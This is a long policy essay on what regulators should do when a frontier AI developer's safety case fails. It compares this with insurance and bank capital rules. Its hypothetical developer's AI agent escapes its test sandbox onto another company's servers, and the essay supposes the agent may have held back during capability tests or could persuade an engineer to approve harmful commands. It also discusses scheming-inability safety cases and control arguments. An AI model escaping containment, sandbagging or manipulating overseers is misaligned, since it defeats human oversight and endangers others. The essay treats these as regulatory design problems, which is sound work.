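# What a regulator should do when a developer's own safety case fails: fallback standards for frontier AI

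## Safety cases, fixed standards and the ways a case can fail

In safety regulation, a fallback standard is the fixed rule that applies to an organisation when the regulator has no valid assessment from it. Such a rule matters only where regulators let organisations use their own assessment instead of a fixed rule, as many do. Large banks may use their own statistical models to calculate the capital they must hold. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore rigs and railways get permission to run them by writing documents that argue the operation is safe enough. These can all be called bespoke assessments, meaning that an organisation designs the assessment for itself and a regulator accepts it in place of a fixed rule.

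Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to write safety cases, and legislators are working out how far to rely on them. No frontier AI law appears to contain a complete rule for what should happen when a safety case fails, and in particular whether the developer should then move to a cruder standard that ignores its circumstances. Most experience with this problem comes from finance and hazardous industry, where the science is much more settled.

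### What a safety case contains

In most AI proposals, the bespoke assessment is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Britain formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that design rules gave companies little reason to think through the safety of a whole system. Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2024. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) set out how a developer might build a safety case and how a regulator could use it. Much of the later work starts from these two papers.

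Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective is the claim the case has to establish, for instance that the system's yearly chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument breaks that claim into smaller ones and explains why they together establish it. The evidence supports the smaller claims with test results, expert judgement and records of how the company works. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as the version of the system, who has access to it, and for how long. In their sketch of a case, the scope allows for some further training and a year of better prompting and tooling. Once the system has used up this allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

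Unlike a file of test results, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. For current models, the easiest argument is inability, meaning that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This argument fails once a model has the dangerous capability. The developer then needs a different one, such as a control argument, in which the developer argues that outside measures like isolation and monitoring would prevent the harm anyway.

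In principle, the developer writes the safety case, someone independent reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to make a decision. Sometimes the regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Frontier AI does not yet have this arrangement. OpenAI announced in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), that it had introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it goes to customers. The company's own Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board. OpenAI is also bringing in staff from four outside organisations as "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only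 two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. But developers still partly decide what "safe" means and when to stop testing, as Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*. Nobody requires them to disclose that these are choices they made.

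### Why regulators accept tailored assessments

A fixed standard applies the same calculation or the same safeguards to everyone, such as a rule that every developer must train its models on machines with no internet connection. Such rules may require a precaution that a harmless model does not need and omit one that a dangerous model does. They also go out of date, because the field changes every few months. Buhl and colleagues add that once a rule fixes the list of precautions, a company gains little by inventing better ones. They also doubt that the regulator should write the rules, because the people who know most about a frontier model work for the company that built it, and some of what they know is hard to pass on even under a duty to disclose.

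A rule is usually short and public, so outsiders can check whether a company has obeyed it, and an official needs little judgement to enforce it. A safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, and whether it is accepted depends on an official's opinion, which leaves room for favouritism. Buhl and colleagues still prefer safety cases for frontier AI, partly because only a handful of rich companies would have to write them. But they would keep some rules. Regulators could mandate particular safeguards, or wait until the frontier has moved on and then turn the best practice from old safety cases into simple requirements for models at the older level.

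A regulator that accepted a tailored case because nobody could write an adequate rule therefore has no adequate rule to apply when the case fails. The fallback has to be a blunter rule that is safe but wasteful, and it is far from obvious that anyone can write even that for frontier AI.

### A hypothetical developer

Suppose a company, Tarn, has trained a frontier model. It sells access to the model, and its own engineers use copies of the model as agents, which work through long tasks with software tools and little supervision. A regulator has accepted Tarn's safety case, which rests on two claims. The capability claim is that the model cannot seriously help someone build a biological weapon. The containment claim is that Tarn's agents cannot leave the closed environment where the company tests them. Then, during a test, an agent escapes onto the open internet and spends an hour on another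 company's servers before an engineer shuts it down.

The containment claim is now false. The capability claim may also be wrong, since an agent that found its own way out may be better at other things than the tests suggested, or may have held back during them. Real agents did break out of test environments in 2026, and OpenAI concluded from the July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that it should not rely only on sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment).

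### Four kinds of failure

Tarn's case may have been inadequate from the start, with a flaw that nobody noticed when the regulator approved it. A review of a real safety case gives an idea of how such flaws are discovered. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its makers did not intend. According to this argument, a model would need both the stealth of the most capable humans and an awareness of its own situation to scheme, and Gemini's test results fell short. A team of six each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing the case. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published case does not define "severe harm", though another DeepMind paper describes it as "incidents consequential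 enough to significantly harm humanity". It also found that the case leaves unclear whether "internal deployment" covers only DeepMind's staff or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees.

The reviewers also disputed the central premise that a model would need stealth to cause serious harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines without any stealth. The reviewers thought the tests gave moderate support for the claim that the model did badly on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but weak support for the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. They could not establish whether DeepMind had ever relied on the document for a release decision, so they may have held a research exercise to a licensing standard. If a regulator had accepted the document, though, there would be no earlier, sounder version to go back to,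 and any other case the same officials had approved would need to be reviewed again.

A case can also fail because the system has changed. Tarn may have given its agents a new tool last month that the accepted case does not cover. Buhl and colleagues want developers to state in advance which changes call for an update, but keeping a case current is hard. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which offers reusable templates for safety cases, lists among its limitations the lack of common standards and of dependable software for revising an argument while the system keeps changing. The immediate remedy may still be simple. The old case covers the old system, so Tarn can remove the tool and keep operating within the original scope while it writes the update.

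A safety case can also fail when the system has not changed but someone learns that a premise is wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how a model for long-running tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that the company's existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored access in part. A case fails in this way only if a careful reviewer could not have known at the time that the premise was wrong; otherwise, the case was never adequate. Going back to an earlier version does not help if that version relied on the same premise. The problem may also extend well beyond one company. If Tarn's agent escaped through an unknown flaw in commercial isolation software, the same premise failed at once for every developer using that software, and an order addressed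 to Tarn alone would leave most of the danger in place.

Tarn may instead have broken a condition of its safety case. It promised that an engineer would watch every test, but nobody was watching that evening. The case's argument may still be sound, so a new technical argument would not fix the breach. Tarn must comply with the condition and perhaps pay a fine. The regulator has better reason to ask whether it can believe Tarn's other promises.

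When an agent gets out, the regulator cannot tell at first which of these four failures has occurred. The diagnosis may take weeks, and whatever standard applies in the meantime has to be tolerable under all four.

### What the regulator has to settle

The regulator must decide tonight what Tarn may keep running. It could order Tarn to shut down everything, including the product its customers use. It could stop only the agents and leave the product on sale, because the product never depended on the containment claim. Or, if a fallback standard exists, it could move Tarn from its safety case to that standard, a step called reversion. Tarn's customers would struggle to judge the matter themselves. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that customers could use a safety case for the underlying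 model to build their own, but that developers do not currently make such cases available.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set the terms of its own graded response. It paused research-cluster work that could run code or reach the internet, later opened a more restricted path, and checked workloads one by one before letting them resume, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

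A stopgap also needs an end date, though it will probably last for months. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for a single round of comments on a document that already existed. Rejection can be faster, and the reviewers say that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early because of the gaps they found at the start. But Tarn has to repair its argument before anyone can review it. In that time, a harsh interim arrangement would do real commercial damage, and a lax one could become permanent without anyone noticing. One way to limit the arrangement is for the developer to submit a remediation plan to the regulator, with dates for making the case compliant again.

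It is unsettled who should have the power to stop a deployment. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would let the government block or reverse deployments that fail testing. OpenAI's proposal of the same month would not give the evaluator that power, a difference that the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* highlights. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" and independent verification of safety claims as gaps. OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have since suggested that companies should prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. Their text leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*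 (2026).

Patching the hole would not restore Tarn's safety case, though Tarn will want to declare the containment claim true again once it has done so. The patch closes one escape route, and the claim was that agents cannot get out by any route. Tarn might do better to replace it with the weaker claim that an escaping agent will set off an alarm and lose its access before it can do much harm. That would be a different safety case, and it would need evidence about alarms. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's monitoring aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming up, but a capable agent could do a lot in that time.

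### Whether AI safety cases can bear the weight

This assumes that an AI safety case is worth restoring, which some specialists doubt. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, complain that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is only one step among many. AI safety cases tend to come at the end, when the developer has looked for problems in a finished model and found none. The danger is "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a conclusion. Frontier AI also lacks industry standards like those that set out what a carmaker has to prove.

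One of their objections bears directly on fallbacks. They reject a suggestion that regulators might turn successful safety cases into fixed standards, because flexibility was the reason for having safety cases at all. That seems right for frontier models, but the objection is weaker against the narrower idea in Buhl and colleagues' paper of codifying good practice for capability levels that the industry has already passed.

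*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether safety cases suit a fast-changing technology at all. The method was developed around mature systems and is less useful where the risks are numerous, ill-defined or hard to model. No safety case can rule out a risk that nobody has thought of, so accepting one may create a false sense of safety, especially about rare and very damaging failures. The paper also finds that developers use capability thresholds inconsistently, some to halt a release and others to trigger more safeguards, often with no margin for error in the tests.

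Advocates of safety cases concede much of this. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although practitioners mostly think well of them. They advise decision-makers not to rely on AI safety cases until the methods are more robust, and say that regulators may want to wait. But they argue that developers should start writing them anyway, because the methods will improve only with practice, and that a dangerous system should stay off the market if nobody can write an adequate case for it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider the gaps in DeepMind's case typical of the field, and offer their own review as proof that a small outside team can find serious problems. Even Feakins and colleagues expect many safety engineering techniques to transfer to AI.

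This argument is a persuasive defence of writing safety cases but a weaker defence of regulating by them. A regulator that follows the advice to wait needs another standard in the meantime, and one that goes ahead should expect cases it has accepted to fail fairly often. The choice of fallback therefore matters more for frontier AI than for an industry with sixty years of practice.

There are five competing answers to what a regulator should do when a developer's own safety case fails. Under European insurance law, the firm must repair its assessment under a dated plan or revert to a fixed formula. Banking regulators often keep the firm's own assessment but build in a safety margin, either as an add-on for the known defect or as a floor that the assessment may not go below. In hazardous industries such as nuclear power, an operator without a valid case is not allowed to operate. Current AI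 law tends to hold the developer to its own frontier AI framework, its published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks. The most drastic answer is to abolish tailored safety cases and put every developer under one fixed standard from the start.

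## Repair the assessment, or revert to a fixed formula

The main advantage of a reversion rule is that a standard is always in force. Without a fallback, a regulator that rejects a safety case can let the company continue under the rejected case, or negotiate an interim arrangement from scratch while the product is on sale. If legislators write the fallback standard beforehand, they choose it before anyone knows which company it will hurt.

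Reversion also lets the regulator act before anyone has established the true risk. If the regulator had to prove a system dangerous first, it might wait a long time and would often lose the argument, because the developer knows its model best. Under a reversion rule, it only has to show that the developer's assessment no longer meets the requirements, or that the developer has failed to carry out its own repair plan.

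The developer can work out in advance what failure would cost, warn its investors, and decide how much to spend on maintaining its safety case. If the regulator instead improvises a restriction during a crisis, the developer gets no warning and can fairly complain that officials made up the rule for the occasion.

All this depends on having a fixed standard worth reverting to. European insurers have one, and the law governing them sets out each step in moving from a failed model to the fixed formula.

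### How the insurance rule works

Solvency II, the EU's insurance directive, requires every insurer to hold a minimum amount of capital against unexpected losses. An insurer can calculate that amount with the standard formula, which applies the same method to every insurer, or with an internal model, a statistical model of its own business. To use an internal model, the insurer must submit evidence that the model meets the directive's standards, and the supervisor has six months from the complete application to decide (Article 112, in *General provisions for the approval of full and partial internal models*, published by EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority). A partial model may cover one type of risk or one major business unit and leave the rest to the formula.

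Article 118, in EIOPA's *Non-compliance of the internal model*, covers models that stop meeting the standards after approval. The insurer must "without delay" present a plan to restore compliance within a reasonable period, or show that the effect of the problem is immaterial. If the insurer fails to carry out its plan, the supervisor may require it to return to the standard formula.

The exemption for immaterial effects keeps small defects from triggering the whole procedure, but the insurer must prove that it applies. The detailed rules on internal models, in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2014), treat an error as material if it could influence the decisions or judgement of anyone who uses the model's results, including the supervisor. An insurer therefore cannot rely on not having lost money yet.

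Article 118 sets no number of days for the plan or the "reasonable period", and it lets the supervisor decide against reversion even after the plan has failed. It also doesn't provide for extra capital during the repair, though supervisors have a separate power to impose an add-on for a known defect. The repair can also be slow. Under Article 115, in EIOPA's *Policy for changing the full and partial internal models*, a major change to a model needs the same prior approval as a new model, so the six months may start again.

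The same directive has a stricter rule elsewhere. A 2025 amendment gives insurers a lighter capital charge on shares they commit to hold for the long term. An insurer that stops meeting the conditions must tell its supervisor immediately, explain within one month how it will fix the problem, and fix it within six months. If it fails, it loses the lighter charge on all such shares for at least two and a half years, and the supervisor has no discretion. Legislators may have made this penalty automatic because losing a concession on some shares is much milder than losing the use of a whole model.

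### Why a firm cannot pick the lower figure

Under Article 117, *Reversion to the standard formula*, an insurer with approval for its model may not return to the formula for the whole or any part of its requirement, except in duly justified circumstances and with the supervisor's consent. This stops insurers from using the model in years when it gives the lower requirement and the formula in the others. Article 113, in EIOPA's *Specific provisions for the approval of partial internal models*, makes it harder to be selective at the start. An insurer that wants to model only some of its risks must justify the limited scope and show that the result reflects its risks more appropriately.

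Supervisors will also see both figures. The original directive allowed them to ask a model user for its requirement under the standard formula, and the 2025 amendment obliges every model user to supply an estimate every two years. The legislators wanted supervisors to be able to compare insurers with one another and over time, but the estimate is just as useful for a fallback, because both sides know roughly how much reverting would change the insurer's requirement before any dispute begins.

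The equivalent rules for bank lending start in the same way. With permission, a bank may use its own estimates of how likely its borrowers are to default. Under Article 146 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, in the part headed *Capital Requirements* (2013), a bank that no longer meets the conditions must notify its supervisor, then either carry out a plan within an agreed period or show that the effect is immaterial. But the article has no further step for a bank that misses the agreed date, so the supervisor would have to use its other powers.

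Article 149, *Conditions to revert to the use of less sophisticated approaches*, is more explicit than its insurance counterpart about voluntary returns. The bank needs prior permission and must show that it is not making the change to reduce its capital, that the nature and complexity of its loans require the change, and that the change would not materially harm its solvency or its ability to manage risk. A firm that gives up its own model may understand its business less well, even if it holds more capital. The same could happen to an AI developer that moved to a fixed standard and stopped studying its model.

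### The automatic version for trading desks

Banks also have to hold capital against losses on the shares, bonds and derivatives they trade, and the international rule for this is much more mechanical. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, part of the global standards that national regulators turn into law, requires each trading desk to keep passing two tests. If a desk fails either one, its positions move to the standardised approach, banking's version of the standard formula, with no plan or period for repair.

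Backtesting compares the model's predictions with what happened. Each day the model produces two loss figures, one that the desk's losses should exceed on only one day in a hundred and one that they should exceed on one day in forty. A day when the loss exceeds a figure counts as an exception for that figure. The bank counts exceptions once for the desk's actual results and once for the results it would have had with the previous day's positions unchanged, and takes the higher count. A day with missing data also counts as an exception, so a bank can't lower its count by losing records.

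In a year of 250 trading days, an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions at the one-in-a-hundred level and about six at the one-in-forty level. The desk fails if it has more than 12 at the first level or more than 30 at the second. These limits are generous. If the days are independent, an accurate model has roughly two chances in a million of going over 12, so a desk that fails almost certainly has a real problem. But a model that produces three times as many exceptions as it should at the one-in-a-hundred level would still pass in most years.

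The profit-and-loss attribution test looks for shortcuts in the risk model. A bank usually prices its positions in one system and measures their risk in another, simpler one. For each of the last 250 days, the test takes the result that each system gives for the same positions, and it compares the two series in two ways:

- The Spearman correlation shows whether the systems put the days in the same order, from worst to best. If P and M are the rankings from the pricing system and the risk model, it equals cov(P, M) / (σ_P × σ_M), and a value of 1 means that the order is identical.
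- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic shows whether the systems give a similar spread of good and bad days. It is the largest value of |F_P(x) − F_M(x)|, where F(x) is the share of days with a result of x or lower. At a value of 0.12, there is some level of profit or loss at which the two counts of days differ by 30.

| Zone | Spearman correlation | KS statistic | Consequence for the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
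| Green | Above 0.80, and | below 0.09 | Keeps the internal model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Keeps the model and pays a capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or | above 0.12 | Moves to the standardised approach |

When one desk fails, the rest of the bank keeps its model. The desk can return once it is back in the green zone and has stayed within the backtesting limits for the past 12 months. But at least 10 per cent of the bank's capital requirement for trading risk must come from desks that still qualify, or the bank loses the right to use internal models at all.

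Very occasionally, a market upheaval may cause accurate models at several banks to fail together. Supervisors may then let the desks keep their models, provided the banks update them as quickly as practicable.

### Second thoughts about the automatic trigger

The Basel Committee finished these rules in January 2019, but by 2026 neither the EU nor Britain was ready to let a failed attribution test alone move a desk off the bank's own model. The EU's version applies from 1 January 2027, after two postponements. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) turned the attribution test into a monitoring exercise until the end of 2029. Until then, a bank may keep using its model for a desk that fails, and must treat the two sets of results as close whatever the test shows. The relief takes effect unless the European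 Parliament or the Council objects within a three-month scrutiny period, which can be extended by another three months, according to The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* (2026). The Commission did not relax the backtesting requirement.

The Commission had two reasons. First, several desks had struggled to pass the test even where the model may not have been at fault. This could happen to a desk that hedges nearly all its risk, because its results stay close to zero and tiny differences between the two systems can change the ranking. Second, other countries were applying the test without consequences, at least at first, and the Commission did not want EU banks to be at a disadvantage.

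The permanent rules are still under discussion. Bautzer (2026) reports in *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* that the relief has done little to encourage European banks to use internal models. Officials discussed changes to the attribution test at a workshop in mid-October, as Wilkes (2026) reported in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before year-end*. The fallback, the standardised approach, is also open to negotiation. In December the Commission was likely to drop a planned discount on it, according to Wilkes (2026) in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, while dealers were asking for a different change, to recognise the benefits of diversification.

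Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach* (2026) explains that Britain will apply most of the new banking rules from 1 January 2027 but the internal-model rules only from 1 January 2028. The news site FIN reports that Britain's regulator has proposed monitoring the attribution test for three years instead of one before the results could affect banks' capital, to gather enough data to set the thresholds properly. The United States published a new proposal in March 2026 that departs from the Basel standards and, the Commission complains, gives no clear starting date.

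This is a bad sign for an automatic trigger in frontier AI. Regulators do not yet trust thresholds based on 250 observations per desk per year, even though those thresholds measure money. An AI regulator would have much less data and would face the same complaints about foreign competitors. It would be sensible to test any numerical trigger in a trial first and keep an ordinary power to order reversion in the meantime.

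### An insurer misses its deadline

To see how the insurance rule works, suppose an insurer, Corvin, has capital of €520 million. Its internal model puts its capital requirement at €400 million, and its latest estimate under the standard formula is €560 million. On 1 March, Corvin finds through its own checks that the model wrongly treats floods in two river valleys as unrelated. After several wet winters, the records show that the valleys now tend to flood together. The rules require an empirical basis for such assumptions, so the model no longer complies. Corvin's actuaries think a corrected model would give a requirement of about €460 million.

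An increase of 15 per cent would plainly influence a supervisor's judgement, so Corvin cannot call the error immaterial, as it might have with a €1 million correction. In mid-March it presents a plan to apply by the end of May for approval of a new flood module. The supervisor will decide by the end of November. Until then Corvin's official requirement stays at €400 million, about €60 million too low, unless the supervisor imposes an add-on.

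Corvin submits no application by the end of May. In September the supervisor concludes that Corvin has not carried out its plan and orders it to use the standard formula. Corvin now has 93 per cent of the capital it needs, down from 130 per cent. The €40 million shortfall triggers a separate procedure. In Ireland, for example, an insurer has two months to submit a realistic recovery plan and six months to restore its cover, under the rule in Better Regulation's *Regulation 146 Non-compliance with Solvency Capital Requirement*. Corvin might therefore have until the following March, a year after it found the error.

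The supervisor never had to decide whether €460 million was the right figure. Corvin is worse off as a result, because under the formula it must hold €100 million more than its actuaries' best estimate, and on that estimate it had enough capital all along. A partial return to the formula would hurt less. If Corvin used the formula only for flood risk and its total requirement came to €480 million, it would have €40 million to spare. However, Article 118 is worded to cover a return to the formula for the requirement as a whole, while Article 117 mentions "the whole or any part". Corvin would probably have to request a partial return under Article 117 and justify it.

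### The same steps for Tarn

Corvin's discovery about the river valleys is comparable to the escape of Tarn's agent. Insurers must be able to identify clearly when each of their model's assumptions would be false. If Tarn had had a similar duty, it would already have written in its safety case that any unauthorised exit disproves the containment claim, and nobody would have spent the first night arguing about whether the case had failed.

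The escape is material under the insurance definition, because any regulator would judge the containment claim differently after hearing about it. This is true even if Tarn objects that the agent damaged nothing and an engineer shut it down after an hour. The exemption should cover something smaller, such as a wrong date on one of several hundred test records.

In its plan, Tarn would offer to replace the containment claim with the weaker claim about alarms. Under a rule like the insurers', such a major change would need new approval. Tarn must collect its evidence before the review, and the outside review of DeepMind's scheming case took three months, so a plan of five or six months would be realistic.

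The insurance timetable is a bad guide for Tarn. While Corvin repairs its model, the missing €60 million matters only if a very large loss arrives, and even then Corvin has €520 million to meet it. But if Tarn ran its agents for six months on a claim it knew to be false, another agent could get out on any day. Tarn should instead follow the same order as the Basel rules for trading desks, under which a desk moves to the fixed standard as soon as it fails and comes back when it passes. The agents would go onto the fixed standard that night, and the repair plan would govern their return.

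Suppose the fixed standard allows agents to run only on machines with no outside connection, with an engineer approving every command. Tarn's commercial product could stay under the safety case, just as a bank's other desks keep their model. But each desk's own daily results support its use of the model, whereas the escape also casts doubt on Tarn's capability claim. The regulator could reasonably leave the product on sale for a short time while someone repeats the capability tests, and apply the fixed standard to the product too if the results are worse.

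Corvin gets six months to find its missing capital. Tarn may be just as unprepared for its fallback. It may have too few engineers to approve every command, for example. But a grace period would defeat the purpose of the standard, so Tarn would have to stop the agents until it had the staff. To prepare, Tarn could do something similar to the estimate that insurers must supply every two years. It could report regularly on which of its systems it could keep running under the fixed standard, and prove it by working that way for a day.

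The numerical tests would carry over to only some of Tarn's claims. Counting exceptions works for events that happen often, such as suspicious actions that the monitoring system fails to flag. But it is almost useless for a claim that something never happens, because the first exception may be the disaster the claim was meant to rule out.

If a flaw in commercial isolation software let the agent out, all the developers that use it might ask for the leniency that the Basel rules allow in a market crisis. The regulator should refuse. Supervisors can be lenient with banks because a sudden change in the markets may cause a good model to fail, whereas a flaw in the software means that all the containment claims are false. Insurers must be able to show that they understand in detail any part of their model that they bought from someone else, and developers could reasonably face the same duty for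 the software that confines their agents.

### When the formula is the wrong standard

The main objection to reversion is that the cruder standard may demand less than the failed assessment did, or may measure the wrong thing. In banking the fixed standard is usually stricter, and the Bank of England described the standardised approach in a June 2026 news release as simpler but typically more demanding. But it isn't guaranteed to be stricter for a particular firm. If Corvin sells an unusual kind of flood cover that the standard formula barely accounts for, the formula might set its requirement at €350 million. Reversion would then cut Corvin's requirement by €50 million because its own assessment failed, even though its actuaries think the requirement should rise by €60 million.

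Article 117 would stop Corvin from asking for this result, and the supervisor could decline to order it, since Article 118 provides only that it "may" do so. Solvency II addresses the problem more directly in Article 119, set out in EIOPA's *Significant deviations from the assumptions underlying the standard formula calculation*. If an insurer's risks differ so much from the formula's assumptions that the formula is inappropriate, the supervisor may require it to use an internal model for the whole calculation or for the risks concerned. Corvin could then use the formula for most of its business but would still have to produce an acceptable model of its flood risk.

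This is a good answer in principle, but it loses part of the advantage of reversion. The supervisor has to state its reasons, so it must again argue about the firm's particular risks, which the firm knows more about. Corvin also has no acceptable flood model, so ordering it to use one would not solve the problem. Until one exists, the supervisor can only estimate the missing amount and add it on, which is possible because the old model, the corrected model and the formula all give results in euros.

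An AI regulator has no such common unit. Suppose Tarn's agents are good at persuading people. The fixed standard requires isolated machines and an engineer to approve commands, but it would do little to stop an agent from persuading the engineer to approve a harmful command. Tarn could comply fully and still be less safe than it was under a sound safety case with strong monitoring. The regulator would need a power like the one in Article 119 to demand a tailored case for that risk, but it could not calculate how much extra isolation would offset the risk of the engineer being persuaded.

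The regulator would do better to ask, when it accepts a safety case, whether the fixed standard would be adequate for that system if the case later failed. The standard may well be adequate for Tarn's product, but it may not be for its persuasive agents. If it isn't, the regulator should tell Tarn at the outset that it will have to switch those agents off if their safety case fails.

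## Keep the assessment and add a safety margin

Reversion forced Corvin to hold €100 million more than its actuaries thought necessary. The supervisor could instead have kept the model and added the missing €60 million. Corvin's requirement would then have been €460 million, and its €520 million of capital would have exceeded that by 13 per cent.

The argument for keeping a flawed assessment and adding a margin is that it may still contain much more information than the rule that would replace it. Corvin's model uses decades of river records and the location of every building Corvin insures. The error concerns a single link between two valleys, but switching to the formula to correct it would discard the rest of the model.

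A margin also avoids a sudden jump in the requirement. The formula raises Corvin's requirement by 40 per cent, and Corvin might have to sell assets at a bad price or turn customers away to meet it. A surcharge can be sized to the defect, so the supervisor can use one for a fault too minor to justify reversion.

Financial regulators can add such a margin in three main ways. They can require extra capital for a particular defect, multiply the model's result when its forecasts prove inaccurate, or set a minimum that no model's result may fall below.

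### An add-on for a known defect

Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35*, the supervisor calculates a capital add-on as a difference:

add-on = requirement under the corrected model − requirement under the current model

For Corvin, this is €460 million − €400 million = €60 million, or 15 per cent of the current requirement. If the difference is at least 10 per cent, the supervisor must treat the defect as significant unless it has strong evidence to the contrary. At 15 per cent or more, it must do so whatever the evidence. But the supervisor has to give the insurer a chance to adapt the model before it imposes the add-on. It can wait up to six months, depending on how badly policyholders might suffer, so Corvin could have spent the whole summer under a requirement that everyone knew was too low.

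Britain uses the same thresholds but also has a second kind of add-on. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Solvency II* (2024), a policy in force since 31 December 2024, allows an add-on for "residual model limitations", which are defects too small to count as significant. The authority, which is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, can set this add-on when it approves a model or a major change to one, so it can approve a model it knows is imperfect. If the new flood module had still been €20 million too low, for example, Corvin could have started using it straight away and held €20 million extra. The authority expects all such add-ons together to stay below 10 per cent of an insurer's requirement. It also considers whether the insurer is likely to fix the limitation within a reasonable time.

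To size an add-on, the authority first tries correcting the assumptions in the model. If that doesn't work, it uses other statistical methods, and as a last resort it looks at the requirements of insurers with similar risks. It doesn't normally let errors in opposite directions cancel out. If Corvin found that its model also overstated storm losses by €30 million, it would usually still have to hold the full €60 million for floods.

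If the authority doubts a model but cannot determine the right figure, it may in exceptional cases add to the capital requirement a proportion of the gap between the model and the standard formula. Corvin's gap is €160 million, so adding half of it would raise the requirement by €80 million to €480 million. The proportion depends on how serious the doubts are and how well the formula fits the insurer. The authority may do this before it considers withdrawing permission for the model, which makes it a kind of partial reversion to the formula.

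The authority must tell the insurer in writing what to fix before the add-on can be removed. It then reviews the add-on regularly and decides whether to keep, change or remove it. The add-on has no automatic expiry date, so an insurer that finds it cheaper to hold the capital than to repair the model might do so for years. The authority also plans to publish summary figures for significant add-ons but not for residual ones, so outsiders will not learn from the figures how many models it has approved with known flaws.

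Supervisors can also impose an add-on for bad management if an insurer's governance prevents it from keeping track of its risks and other measures are unlikely to help. There is no model to correct in that case, and supervisors set the amount using their judgement and what similar insurers had to add. Tarn's broken promise that an engineer would watch every test is a comparable failure, but an AI regulator would have few similar cases to consult.

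### A multiplier for bad forecasts

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision uses the same daily comparison for a whole bank as for a single trading desk, but the consequence for the bank is usually a surcharge. The bank counts its exceptions at the one-in-a-hundred level only, then multiplies its modelled capital requirement by a number that depends on the count.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
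|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

Suppose the modelled figure is €200 million. With four exceptions, the bank needs 1.50 × €200 million = €300 million. With seven, it needs 1.83 × €200 million = €366 million, which is 22 per cent more.

According to the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the increase is supposed to bring a weak model back to the standard of one exception in a hundred days. Seven exceptions in 250 days is a rate of 2.8 per cent. If daily results follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed 1.91 standard deviations on 2.8 per cent of days and 2.33 standard deviations on 1 per cent. The model's figure therefore has to be multiplied by 2.33 / 1.91, or about 1.22, which is also the ratio of 1.83 to 1.50.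 Very large losses are more common in real markets than in a normal distribution, so the correction may need to be larger.

A good model sometimes lands in the amber zone by chance. If the days are independent and the model is accurate, each day has a 1 per cent chance of being an exception, and the probability of exactly k exceptions is

P(k) = C(250, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The probabilities for five or more add up to 10.8 per cent. About one accurate model in nine will therefore incur a surcharge in a given year.

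Starting the surcharge at ten exceptions would have spared these banks, but a model that produces exceptions at three times the proper rate would then avoid the surcharge in 78 per cent of years. Even with the present threshold of five, a model with twice the proper rate has a 44 per cent chance of avoiding it. No single threshold catches most of the bad models and spares nearly all the good ones, so the Committee chose a sliding scale.

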